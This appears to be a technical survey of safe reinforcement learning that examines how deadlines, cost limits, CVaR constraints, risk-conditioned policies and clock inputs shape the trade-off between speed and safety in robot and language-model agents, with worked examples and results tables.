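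| Task | Violation | PPO, ordinary | PPO, hard | PPO-Lagrangian, ordinary | PPO-Lagrangian, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic Venture | Touching lava | 51.64 | 15.47 | 42.40 | 1.15 |
| Remedy Rush | Picking up poison | 50.78 | 18.09 | 36.37 | 0.01 |
| Armament Burden | Carrying too much | 9.68 | 13.97 | 7.51 | 0.01 |
| Precipice Plunge | Falling too far | 243.42 | 38.40 | 147.24 | 194.4 |

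The hard rule made PPO-Lagrangian so cautious that it achieved almost nothing in the first three tasks or in the two remaining tasks, which involve shooting. Tomilin and colleagues designed every task so that an agent can always avoid costs, so these results reflect a failure to learn rather than an impossible task.

In Precipice Plunge, by contrast, the agent has to get to the bottom of a cave quickly, either by jumping or by taking a winding staircase. Under the ordinary rule, the aggressive policy, PPO, jumps and earns more reward than the cautious one, PPO-Lagrangian. Under the hard rule, in the same cave, PPO's first leap ends the episode, while PPO-Lagrangian learns to reach the bottom without a damaging fall and earns five times as much reward as PPO. Neither test shows how the result would change if the agent had 30 seconds instead of 60.

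### Arriving and surviving

A robot may reach its goal on time and fall over a moment later. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this in twelve tasks. Each episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls or, in some tasks, enters a hazard. They compared their method, Safe-CRL, with Scaling-CRL, which it extends. Goal coverage is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal at least once. Survival time is the number of steps before a failure or the time limit, and time at goal is the number of steps spent in the goal area. The Ant in the table is a four-legged robot.

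| Task | Method | Goal coverage | Survival time | Time at goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Goal | Scaling-CRL | 87.2% | 422 | 277 |
| Ant Goal | Safe-CRL | 81.0% | 911 | 684 |
| Ant Big Maze | Scaling-CRL | 62.4% | 300 | 122 |
| Ant Big Maze | Safe-CRL | 51.8% | 768 | 371 |
| Humanoid Goal | Scaling-CRL | 60.9% | 146 | 22 |
| Humanoid Goal | Safe-CRL | 78.5% | 386 | 266 |

Safe-CRL survived longer on average and spent more time at the goal in all twelve tasks, but its goal coverage was lower in five. In Ant Big Maze, Scaling-CRL reaches the goal in about ten more trips per hundred, so an owner who only needs a parcel to arrive would prefer it. One who needs the robot again afterwards would probably prefer Safe-CRL.

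These measures do not include arrival time, but they sometimes set an upper bound on it. In Ant Goal, Safe-CRL's robot spent an average of about 844 steps at the goal (684 / 0.81) in episodes in which it got there. Each episode had 1,000 steps, so its average arrival was no later than about step 156. The same calculation gives a much weaker bound for Scaling-CRL, about step 683, because its robots spent less time at the goal and often fell. Recording the step of first arrival would allow a direct comparison at any deadline.

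### Varying the deadline and the cost limit together

A search found no studies that vary the deadline in Safety Gym, though a few vary something similar. *SGPC* (2026) tests cost limits of 25, 15 and 5 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks but keeps the maximum episode length at 1,000 steps. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* varies how many steps the algorithm collects between updates. Milosevic and colleagues gave their methods a larger "step budget", but this is a training budget.

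The closest is *SPoRt* (2025), which is about guarantees for an agent that must reach a target and avoid unsafe states within T steps. It puts an upper bound on the probability of failure:

ε_task = ε_base × α^T

Here ε_base is the bound for an existing base policy, and α limits how far a new policy may depart from it at each step. A shorter deadline makes α^T smaller, but it can leave more of the base policy's runs unfinished, which raises ε_base. The new policy's bound is therefore lowest at an intermediate deadline. The researchers examined deadlines from 0 to 100 steps and chose 21. With α = 1.246, α^T is about 100 at 21 steps and would be more than 3 billion at 100. They varied the deadline to get a better guarantee, not to compare cautious and aggressive policies.

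A small example shows why a test should vary both limits. Suppose the warehouse has three routes: the shortcut through the oil (100 steps, cost 8), a route that clips the edge of the spill (120 steps, cost 2) and the dry detour (140 steps, cost 0). The robot may choose its route at random or stay at the start, and its average cost must be within the limit. The highest possible on-time rates are:

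| Deadline | Cost limit 0 | Cost limit 1 | Cost limit 4 | Cost limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 steps | 0% | 12.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 130 steps | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The conflict between speed and safety appears when the deadline and the cost limit are both tight. A study that used only the 150-step deadline or only the cost limit of 8 would not find it. Each row of the table gives part of the speed-safety frontier.

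A researcher could run this test in Safety Gym by ending each trip at its first goal. Because the layout changes every time, a fixed step limit would be too loose on some trips and impossible to meet on others. Setting the deadline at, say, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the fastest safe time for each layout would make each deadline equally tight across layouts. The results for each combination of deadline and cost limit should include the four outcomes, the cost per goal, the longest unsafe run and the average cost of the worst episodes.

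That last figure needs many test episodes. *SGPC* uses 500 per method, so the worst 5 per cent contains 25 episodes, but 5 per cent of a ten-episode test would be only half an episode. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, instead reports average cost as a multiple of the limit.

A frontier measured with trained policies shows only what current methods have achieved. On the hardest level of Precipice Plunge, the best trained policy within the cost limit had a return of 54.0 and a cost of 49.6. A human player averaged a return of 104.6 and a cost of 21.5 over ten episodes. Someone who saw only the trained policies would have overestimated how much safety a player must give up to descend quickly.

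### Retrained or cut off early

A researcher can test a shorter deadline in two ways: stop an existing policy sooner, or train a new one for the shorter deadline. The Queue of Cars shows how much the results can differ. Under the same assumptions as before, these are the outcomes after 12 steps:

| Policy | Reaches the exit | Crashes | Times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for 15 steps, stopped after 12 | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.675 |
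| Best policy for 12 steps | 0.400 | 0.546 | 0.054 |
| Always safe | 0.073 | 0 | 0.927 |

When the policy planned for 15 steps is stopped after 12, it arrives hardly more often than a car that never overtakes, but it crashes in a quarter of episodes. This measures how badly a surprise deadline disrupts the policy, not the best result possible in 12 steps. That best result is more than five times as good.

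Both tests are useful, since deadlines sometimes change without warning, but their results need separate labels. The first test requires no extra training. If the policy cannot observe the deadline, the researcher can run it once with a long limit, record its arrival step and the cost at each step, and use that record to determine the outcome for every shorter deadline. Retraining for four deadlines and three cost limits, with five runs of each combination, takes 60 training runs per method and task.

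Retraining can also give misleading results. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal within 20,000 steps under different time limits. The limit changed the count, and higher counts were associated with better performance after training. A very short limit gives the agent little chance of finding the goal, while a long one can leave it stuck where it learns nothing. A policy trained for a tight deadline may therefore do badly because it rarely reached the goal in training, not because the deadline forces a choice between speed and safety.

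Testing every trained policy at every deadline would reveal some of these cases. If a policy trained with a 150-step deadline does better at a 100-step deadline than the policy trained for that deadline, and causes no more harm, then the policy trained for 100 steps has not learned the best behaviour for its own deadline.

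## How do training methods set a policy's level of caution?

To trace a speed-safety frontier, a researcher needs policies with different levels of caution. Training can penalize safety cost at a fixed rate, limit its average, limit its average over the worst episodes, or forbid it altogether. These rules can produce very different behaviour on the same task.

In the earlier example of the two warehouse routes, suppose the deadline is 120 steps and the cost limit is 4. Only the shortcut through the oil, which has a safety cost of 8, gets the agent there in time. Arriving gives a return of 1. The agent can also decline to try, for a return of 0 and a safety cost of 0.

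### A fixed penalty

If the designer subtracts a penalty w for each unit of safety cost, the shortcut is worth 1 − 8w. The agent should take it on every trip when w is below 1/8 and never when w is above 1/8. At exactly 1/8, both choices are equally good, and so is any mixture of them. So no fixed penalty will reliably produce an agent that takes the shortcut on half of its trips.

The critical penalty also changes with the task. If the spill were twice as long, the shortcut would involve 16 units of hazard and the critical penalty would be 1/16 per unit. A penalty of 0.1 would then make the robot drive through the oil in the original warehouse and stand still in the one with the longer spill. With a 150-step deadline, any penalty above zero makes the dry detour the best choice.

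Raising a collision penalty does not always reduce collisions by much. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, trained a simulated robot with many different collision penalties and tested it at several of them. The standard penalty was 10, the same size as the reward for reaching the goal. When the robot's sensors covered only the area ahead, doubling the penalty reduced the average number of collisions per episode only from 1.60 to 1.58. When the sensors gave sparse readings from all directions, doubling it reduced the average from 1.23 to 0.81. One possible reason for the difference is that a robot can't avoid an obstacle it hasn't detected.

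### A Lagrange multiplier

With a Lagrange multiplier, the designer chooses the cost limit and the training algorithm searches for the price. After each batch of episodes, it updates the price λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + a × (J − d))

Here J is the average safety cost per episode in the batch, d is the cost limit, and a is a learning rate that sets how fast the penalty weight changes. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, used a rule of this kind in Safety Gym so that they could set an acceptable cost in advance instead of tuning a penalty by hand.

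In the warehouse, the best policy within the limit takes the shortcut in 50 per cent of episodes, because 0.5 × 8 = 4. The price updates may never settle on it. Suppose that λ starts at zero, a is 0.01, and the agent learns the best response to each price before the next update:

| Update | Price | Best policy at that price | Cost per episode | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always take the shortcut | 8 | +0.04 |
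| 2 | 0.04 | Always take the shortcut | 8 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.08 | Always take the shortcut | 8 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 0.12 | Always take the shortcut | 8 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 0.16 | Stay at the start | 0 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 0.12 | Always take the shortcut | 8 | +0.04 |
| 7 | 0.16 | Stay at the start | 0 | −0.04 |

The last two rows repeat forever. The average cost over the cycle is 4, exactly at the limit, but the final policy either always drives through the oil or never moves, depending on when training stops. A lower learning rate keeps the penalty per unit of cost closer to 1/8, but the policy still alternates. The designer could save both policies and toss a coin before each trip, which would give the best result within the limit.

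A neural network changes more gradually than the agent in the table, but it can still overshoot. The penalty rises while the agent takes the shortcut in more than half of its episodes, so it peaks when that share falls to 50 per cent. The penalty is still above 1/8 at that point, so the share keeps falling. The agent is most cautious when the penalty drops below 1/8, and the same process then begins in reverse.

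*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) lists this kind of instability among the main weaknesses of constrained training methods. Its results also suggest that a policy can meet a limit on average cost while some episodes far exceed it. On a Safety Gym task with a cost limit of 40, the constrained method FOCOPS had an average cost of 31.7, with a standard deviation of 93.5. Because costs are never negative, five training runs with that average could not vary so widely. The standard deviation presumably describes individual episodes, in which case at least one must have had a cost of about 300.

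### A limit on the worst episodes

A CVaR constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes. If shortcut trips have a cost of 8 and all other trips have a cost of 0, a limit of 4 on the worst 10 per cent of episodes lets the agent take the shortcut in at most 5 per cent of all episodes. Shortcut trips then make up half of the worst tenth, which brings its average cost to 4.

An algorithm needs to estimate this tail average during training. A standard formula, which Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, use for robot planning, turns it into an ordinary average:

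CVaR = the smallest value, over all thresholds v, of v + (1/q) × E[max(X − v, 0)]

Here X is the cost of an episode and q is the fraction of episodes counted as the worst. For the 5 per cent policy the best threshold is 0, and the formula gives 10 × 0.05 × 8 = 4. The algorithm can compute the part in brackets for each episode, average it, and multiply the result by a penalty weight, as it would with an ordinary cost.

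In the warehouse, however, no penalty weight makes the 5 per cent policy the best one. At a weight of λ, that policy is worth 0.05 − 4λ, always driving is worth 1 − 8λ, and staying is worth 0, so one of the two extremes is always better. At λ = 1/8, for example, both extremes are worth 0 and the 5 per cent policy is worth −0.45. Once the agent uses the shortcut in a tenth of episodes, using it more often no longer raises the CVaR, so an agent that accepts the full penalty does best by driving every time. If the agent fully optimises its behaviour at each weight, it will alternate between the extremes, as it did with the limit on average cost.

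The result also depends on when the algorithm calculates the CVaR. If it does so over whole episodes, before the agent chooses a route, 5 per cent of trips may use the shortcut. If it checks the limit after the choice, the cost of the shortcut is certain to be 8, so the rule never allows it.

Markowitz and colleagues kept the limit on average cost but gave episodes with low returns more influence on learning. In their main setting, an episode's weight is proportional to exp(−0.5z), where z is the position of its return on a standard bell curve. An episode at the 10th percentile (z = −1.28) therefore counts about 3.6 times as much as one at the 90th, whereas CVaR would give the better episode no weight.

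Markowitz and colleagues tested their pessimistic training method on six of the more crowded Safety Gym tasks, with the cost limit set at half of what an unconstrained agent incurred. In all six, it earned more reward at the same cost than every other method they tried. They attribute this partly to wider exploration and partly to practice where the agent was weakest. An agent trained to emphasise its best episodes became good at a small part of the task and neglected the rest. Pessimism during training therefore need not make a policy slow, although too much of it reduced the reward.

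### A zero-cost requirement

A zero-cost rule forbids the shortcut, so the agent never arrives within a 120-step deadline. The other limits have the same effect when d is 0, because costs can't be negative and an average of zero therefore requires practically every episode to have no cost.

These are the largest shares of episodes in which each rule allows the shortcut:

| Rule | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 7 | d = 8 |
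|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most d | 0% | 25% | 50% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Average of the worst 10% at most d | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 8.75% | 100% |
| Zero cost | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CVaR rule jumps from under 10 per cent to 100 per cent at a limit of 8, because no episode can exceed that limit. Loosening the limit from 7.9 to 8 would turn a very cautious robot into one that always drives through the oil.

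These rules change how often the agent attempts the crossing, but they don't make the crossing safer. With a limit of 4, the rule for average cost produces 50 arrivals and a total cost of 400 over 100 trips, while the CVaR rule produces 5 arrivals and a total cost of 40. The cost per arrival is 8 under both rules.

When the limit is zero, J − d is never negative, so a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. A robot that runs into hazards while still learning to steer therefore raises the multiplier permanently, even if it later learns to avoid them. Designers can instead block unsafe actions directly, but Gorbov and colleagues point out that such methods need either a model of how the robot moves or hand-written safety rules.

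It is also hard to confirm that a policy meets a zero-cost requirement. Even if 500 test episodes produce no safety cost, the true share of unsafe episodes could be as high as 0.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Adjustable caution

All of these methods fix the level of caution during training. A designer who wants to change it later can use distributional reinforcement learning. A standard algorithm predicts the average return of each action, while a distributional one predicts the range of possible returns.

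Suppose a robot can squeeze through a gap, with equally likely returns of 10, 10, 10 and −6, or go round, with a certain return of 5. The gap has the better average, 6 against 5, so a robot that maximises average return goes through. Over the worst half of outcomes, the gap averages only 2, so a robot that considers only that half goes round, even if both use the same predictions.

The network usually represents the range by its quantiles. The 10 per cent quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below in 10 per cent of cases. When the network learns this quantile, the algorithm penalises a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. This pushes the prediction down until only a tenth of the outcomes lie below it. The algorithm builds up the range for a whole episode one step at a time, through the relation

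Z(s, a) = r + γ × Z(s′, a′)

where Z is the uncertain return from taking action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The two sides are equal in distribution, meaning that they have the same possible values with the same probabilities.

An earlier algorithm, DSAC, learned policies for continuous movements in this way but needed separate training for each level of caution. In 2021, Choi and colleagues introduced RC-DSAC, which makes the level an input to the network. Such a policy is called risk-conditioned. The algorithm draws the level, a number β between 0 and 1, at the start of each training episode and keeps it fixed throughout. With β = 0.25, the agent judges actions by the worst quarter of their predicted returns, and with β = 1, by the average of all predicted returns. A user can then choose any β without retraining.

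Choi and colleagues trained the robot in 500 simulated environments and tested it in 50 new ones. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a new goal after each arrival. The reward included a small penalty per step, so it reflected speed as well as collisions. The table compares RC-DSAC with SAC, a standard algorithm that predicts only averages:

| Policy | Sensors ahead only: collisions | Sensors ahead only: reward | Sparse sensors: collisions | Sparse sensors: reward |
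|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-DSAC, β = 0.25 | 0.67 | 403.9 | 0.19 | 487.8 |
| RC-DSAC, β = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451.3 | 0.29 | 512.0 |
| RC-DSAC, β = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452.0 | 0.42 | 507.6 |
| RC-DSAC, β = 1 | 1.15 | 458.8 | 0.55 | 505.2 |
| SAC | 1.76 | 476.7 | 1.62 | 491.8 |

Making the policy moderately cautious by lowering β from 1 to 0.5 cut collisions by almost half with either kind of sensor. The reward fell by less than 2 per cent when the sensors covered only the area ahead, and rose slightly when they were sparse. With sensors covering only the area ahead, lowering β further to 0.25 reduced the reward by another tenth without reducing collisions. The study does not report how often the robot reached its goals.

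The researchers also tested a real robot on a 53.7-metre course through an office. RC-DSAC averaged 110.5 seconds at both β = 0.25 and β = 0.75, with no collisions at the first setting and one at the second. A separately trained DSAC policy with β = 0.25 also avoided collisions but averaged 134.5 seconds, and would have missed a two-minute deadline in both directions. SAC averaged 113 seconds and had five collisions. Each policy made only one run in each direction, so these averages are not reliable.

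### Preference-augmented training

Zhang and colleagues, who simulated the surface vehicle among vortices, object that methods like RC-DSAC keep β the same for a whole episode, so the policy is not trained to change its caution partway through, and that CVaR discards all the better outcomes. Their own training method gives random weights to different parts of the range of predicted outcomes at each decision, and these weights gradually become equal during training.

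They also propose a way to choose actions after training. For each action, the vehicle calculates a pessimistic average in which bad outcomes count for more, with weights

w_k proportional to exp(−m × z_k)

where z_k is one of the predicted returns and m sets how strongly the weights favour bad outcomes. A limit ρ controls how far the weights may depart from equality. The researchers chose ρ = 0.005 for the surface vehicle after trying different values on separate test scenarios.

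This is very mild caution. If returns follow a bell curve, the pessimistic average lies √(2ρ) standard deviations below the ordinary average, or 0.1 at this value of ρ. The average of the worst quarter, which gave very poor results with the same network, lies 1.27 standard deviations below. In the hardest of the three settings, the vehicle succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trips with the mild rule and 82.7 per cent with the ordinary average, a difference of six trips in 150. Most of the improvement over older methods therefore came from the varied training.

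A second experiment, with a simulated indoor drone, shows the conflict between caution and time more clearly. Its standard network trained with a different CVaR level in each episode, much like RC-DSAC.

| Training | Caution during the test | Success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Worst 50% of outcomes | 70.2% | 6.2% | 23.7% |
| Varied | Ordinary average | 84.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
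| Varied | Mild pessimism | 84.3% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Varied | More cautious near obstacles | 75.7% | 5.2% | 19.2% |

The last column covers trips that ended in neither success nor collision. These are presumably time-outs, since collisions again include leaving the area. Compared with mild pessimism, becoming more cautious near obstacles prevented about two collisions per hundred trips but added about ten time-outs. The extra caution is probably worth it if an owner would accept five or more late arrivals to avoid one crash.

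### Planning against bad futures

Han and Zhu apply CVaR in a planner, which has no trained policy and compares possible movements while the robot drives. At each moment it keeps several guesses about how nearby obstacles will move, and gives more weight to those that have predicted recent movements well. It then samples possible futures and gives each candidate movement the score

average progress − λ × CVaR of the risk

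The robot makes the movement with the highest score, unless a separate safety filter finds that it would come too close to an obstacle.

Han and Zhu argue against judging a movement by its worst sampled future. Suppose a movement earns 3 units of progress, and 19 of 20 sampled futures have a risk of 0 while one has a risk of 10. With a risk weight of λ = 0.5, the worst-case score is 3 − 5 = −2, so the robot waits, which scores 0. The CVaR of the worst 10 per cent, which averages the two worst futures, is 5. This gives a score of 0.5, so the robot moves. Worst-case scoring also makes the robot more cautious as the number of samples increases. If an extreme future has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each sample, 20 samples include one 18 per cent of the time and 100 samples 63 per cent of the time. The robot may then brake, take long detours or never finish, even though its surroundings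 have not changed.

In 60 simulated trips through a bottleneck with moving obstacles, the full planner always reached the goal without a collision. A version that used average risk instead of CVaR had one collision. A version with CVaR but no safety filter succeeded in 18 per cent of trips, collided in 47 per cent and timed out in 35 per cent. Removing the filter therefore worsened the results far more than changing the risk measure did.

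Han and Zhu's cautious planner also needed about half a second to compute each decision, whereas the extra calculation in Zhang and colleagues' method took 12 milliseconds. On a public benchmark with moving obstacles, Han and Zhu's planner reached the goal in 80 per cent of trips by the benchmark's own criterion, compared with 97 and 93 per cent for two established planners.

### Collapse into inaction

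A price that suits a skilled agent can stop a beginner from ever becoming skilled. Suppose that every attempt at the shortcut costs 8, but the agent steers so badly that it arrives with probability s. At a fixed price of 0.05, an attempt is worth

s − 8 × 0.05 = s − 0.4

A skilled agent that always arrives gains 0.6 per attempt. A beginner that arrives 10 per cent of the time loses 0.3 per attempt on average, so it does better by standing still. Once it stops trying, it gets no more practice, so its success rate stays below the 40 per cent needed to break even.

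A Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero gives the agent some time to learn before the penalty for hitting hazards takes effect. If the agent stops moving anyway, it hits fewer hazards than the limit allows, so the penalty falls and the shortcut becomes worth trying again. But this helps only if the agent still tries the shortcut occasionally, and the penalty can't fall when the limit is zero.

Gorbov and colleagues found several constrained methods in or close to this state. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot has 500 steps to get round a C-shaped wall, with a cost of 1 for each step too close to a wall. The table compares the results with those on CarGoal, a Safety Gym task:

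| Method | Maze: success | Maze: cost (limit 25) | CarGoal: reward | CarGoal: cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 0% | 6.8 | 6.1 | 36.1 |
| SafeDreamer | 0% | 13.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 0% | 19.4 | 15.2 | 31.7 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 13% | 133.5 | 8.2 | 53.7 |
| ITES, the researchers' method | 88% | 15.2 | 18.3 | 21.7 |

CUP, SafeDreamer and FOCOPS met the limit in the maze mainly because the robot stayed in place. On CarGoal, SafeDreamer did move, but it took none of the 40 unsafe steps it was allowed and earned about a third of the reward that ITES earned.

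The robots may have stood still in the maze more because of the reward than because of safety costs. The reward depended on the straight-line distance to the goal, so a robot had to accept a lower reward for a while to get round the wall. Gorbov and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty for single-policy methods. A penalty for coming close to walls would further discourage such a robot from moving, but removing the penalty would not necessarily get it to the goal.

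### The SafeMaze experiment

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeMaze, a task that isolates the choice between trying and giving up. Every maze has a solution, and the agent has 50 steps to reach the goal. It can instead take a clear passage to a safe square. Reaching the goal earns 1, reaching the safe square earns 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earns 0.

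The researchers trained a small image-processing network with 4 million parameters, which had already had a little training, to solve mazes. They used GRPO and RLOO, two algorithms common in language-model training. Both have the agent attempt the same maze several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the average. Within a few updates, the agent went to the safe square every time and stopped solving mazes.

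The reward for giving up affects how cautious the agent becomes, as the penalty does in the warehouse. At the original reward, trying for the goal is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time, so an untrained agent that succeeds less often does better to give up and take the safe square. When Arora and colleagues lowered the reward to 0.1, RLOO produced an agent that almost never used the safe square. At 0.2 the agent kept some of its ability to reach the goal but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it always gave up. Adding a bonus for varied behaviour did not help.

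This explains why the agent starts to give up, whereas the researchers explain why it can't recover. They prove that as fewer attempts end differently from the rest, the training signal shrinks proportionally. If the agent reaches the goal in only one attempt out of 1,000 and otherwise ends at the safe square, then in 98 per cent of groups of 16 attempts, every attempt ends at the safe square. All 16 get the same score, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

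### Remedies

Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with a different objective, which they call GracefulRL:

(1 − c) × log(P[success]) + c × log(1 − P[error])

where c is the reward for giving up. The logarithm of a probability falls steeply as the probability approaches zero, so the objective strongly resists any policy that never succeeds. In the example with one success per thousand attempts, the average push towards the goal is about 1,000 times as strong as under the average reward. The algorithm still has to sample a success before it can reinforce one, and the method worked better with more attempts per maze.

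After 20,000 training steps in SafeMaze, GracefulRL reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than two alternatives. One kept the reward for the safe square below the agent's current success rate and raised that reward as the agent improved. The other changed the training updates to make it easier to leave a poor policy.

The same collapse occurred in language models. Arora and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 0.4 for answering that it did not know. RLOO produced a model that always gave this answer. GracefulRL produced one that solved 21 per cent of the problems and declined 58 per cent. They also trained a larger model to play Minesweeper with a limited number of turns, where giving up meant avoiding mines without clearing the board:

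| Training | Reward for giving up | Mine hit | Board cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for giving up (MaxRL) | 0 | 17.0% | 67.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 13.4% | 66.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 6.0% | 77.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 5.6% | 73.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Without a reward for giving up, the model hit more mines in the later turns, when clearing the board had become unlikely and a safe move earned nothing. With a reward of 0.5, it hit far fewer in those turns and cleared more boards. The researchers suggest that avoiding mines kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

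GracefulRL also changes the agent's objective. If an attempt at a particular maze can succeed at most 10 per cent of the time and c is 0.4, the agent maximises the average reward by always giving up. The new objective is highest when the agent tries with probability (1 − c)/(1 − s), where s is the success rate of an attempt. Here that is 0.6/0.9, or 67 per cent. In practice the agent will give up more often than this, because a group of attempts with no successes reinforces only giving up. Still, a designer who needs very few errors should measure the error rate instead of assuming that c determines it.

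As in RC-DSAC, a single model can learn several levels of caution. Arora and colleagues added an instruction to each mathematics problem, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses, and trained the model with a different value of c for each instruction. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so most of the answers the model withheld would have been wrong.

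Breaking a long task into shorter ones can also prevent inaction by robots in mazes. Gorbov and colleagues tested a version of TD3-Lagrangian that set easier goals after each failure. Its success rate in the C-shaped maze rose from 13 to 38 per cent, but its safety cost of 83.6 was more than three times the limit.

The ITES method uses two policies. One chooses a point about ten steps ahead, and the other moves the robot there. A learned model of safety costs steers the first policy towards safe points, and a Lagrange multiplier limits the expected safety cost of the rest of the trip. The second policy trains partly on movements predicted by a learned model of the robot's surroundings. The robot can therefore learn to complete short movements before it can complete the whole route.

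The division into short movements seems to have got the robot round the wall. In the C-shaped maze, two simpler versions with the same division, one with no safety method, succeeded about as often as ITES. The safety components reduced the cost. In a harder, W-shaped maze, ITES succeeded in 35 per cent of episodes with an average cost of 183, just within a limit of 200, while no single-policy method succeeded in more than 5 per cent.

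## Can a policy adjust its caution as time runs out?

The risk-conditioned policies of Choi and colleagues keep one level of caution for a whole episode, but the best level often depends on how the trip is going. A robot with time to spare can take a detour that would make a late robot miss its deadline. To tell these cases apart, the policy needs the remaining time as an input. If each trip has a cost limit, the policy also needs the unused part of that limit as an input.

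### Why the clock has to be an input

A policy whose input doesn't include the remaining time can't follow the best rule for the Queue of Cars, because it treats states that differ only in the time left as identical. This is called state aliasing.

Aliasing also disrupts learning. Pardo and colleagues point out that, to an agent without a clock, the time limit looks like a random event whose probability depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent stays at the start for a whole 100-step episode, 1 per cent of its steps there end the episode, but if it always leaves at once, none do.

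An agent with a clock learns a separate value for each amount of time left:

v(s, τ) = E[discounted rewards over the remaining τ steps, starting from state s]

where τ is the time budget T minus the steps already taken. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards r + γ × v(s′, τ − 1), or towards r alone if the episode has just ended. Without τ, it uses both targets for the same state, and the estimate settles somewhere between them.

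The small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 shows the damage. With three-step episodes and a charge of 1 per move, an agent without a clock learns that a cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. For cells farther away, Pardo and colleagues derive the value

v = ⅔ × (−1 + 0.99 × value of the best neighbouring cell) − ⅓

because a third of the steps are the last of their episode. This works out at 31.3 two steps from the goal, 19.7 at three steps and 12.0 at four. Nobody can cover four steps in three, so the true value of that last cell is 0, for staying put. The agent headed for the nearest goal anyway and paid for the wasted moves. The best policy on this grid doesn't need a clock, so here the clock matters only because it keeps the training targets consistent.

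The same study compared PPO with and without the clock on 19 simulated control tasks, such as hopping, walking and balancing a pole, with ten training runs each. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two versions often did equally well at first, but the version without a clock later stopped improving on tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid. As an agent gets better at staying upright, more of its episodes last until the time limit, so it trains on the conflicting targets more often. Without a discount, the version that had no clock often failed badly. In the pole task, each step upright earns 1, so a good agent's undiscounted value falls from 1,000 at the start to 1 just before the end, but an agent without a clock learns the same value for both moments.

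These results, now several years old, show that a clock helps an agent learn a task with a time limit. However, the tasks had no separate safety cost, so the results provide little evidence about caution.

### Adding the safety cost that is left

Suppose a warehouse robot has to drive through two aisles. In each aisle it can use a clean lane, which takes 70 steps, or an oily lane, which takes 50 steps and has a safety cost of 4. The time budget is 145 steps, and the total safety cost must stay within 4 on every trip, not just on average. In 30 per cent of trips, a forklift in the first aisle delays the robot by 15 steps. In 20 per cent of trips, independently of the forklift, an unavoidable leak in the first aisle adds a safety cost of 2.

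The robot should start in the clean lane. What it should do in the second aisle depends on what has happened so far:

| What the policy observes | Choice in the second aisle | On time | Average safety cost | Trips over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Always clean | 70% | 0.4 | 0% |
| Position | Always oily | 100% | 4.4 | 20% |
| Position and time left | Oily if late | 100% | 1.6 | 6% |
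| Position and cost left | Oily if the limit allows it | 94% | 3.6 | 0% |
| Position, time left and cost left | Oily if late and the limit allows it | 94% | 1.36 | 0% |

The robot needs both a clock and a record of its safety cost to avoid unnecessary oil and stay within its safety-cost limit on every trip. The clock lets it drive through oil only when it needs to, and the record lets it do so only when it can still stay within the limit.

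The state therefore becomes (s, τ, b), where b is the safety cost left. After an action with safety cost c, the updates are

τ′ = τ − 1

b′ = b − c

and the value of the best policy is

V(s, τ, b) = the largest value, over all actions, of E[r + V(s′, τ′, b′)]

V is minus infinity whenever b is below zero, which rules out any action that might break the limit. Otherwise, V is 0 when no time is left or the trip is over.

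A table of these values grows quickly. With 1,000 positions, 150 time steps and 26 levels of remaining cost, it has 3.9 million entries. A neural network can estimate values for combinations it has not met, but it needs practice across the whole range. A simple training procedure is:

```
repeat for each training episode:
    draw a time budget T and a cost limit d at random
    s ← start state;  τ ← T;  b ← d
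    while τ > 0 and the trip is not over:
        choose action a from the policy, given (s, τ, b),
            or occasionally at random
        carry out a and record r, c and s′
        τ′ ← τ − 1;  b′ ← b − c
        if b′ < 0: mark this step as a failure and end the trip
        store (s, τ, b, a, r, s′, τ′, b′)
        s ← s′;  τ ← τ′;  b ← b′
    update the value estimates and the policy from stored steps
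```

The time left (τ) and the safety cost budget left (b) do not affect how the robot moves, so the algorithm can reuse a stored step with other values of τ and b. For example, it can treat a step with a safety cost of 1 as lowering b from 10 to 9 or from 3 to 2.

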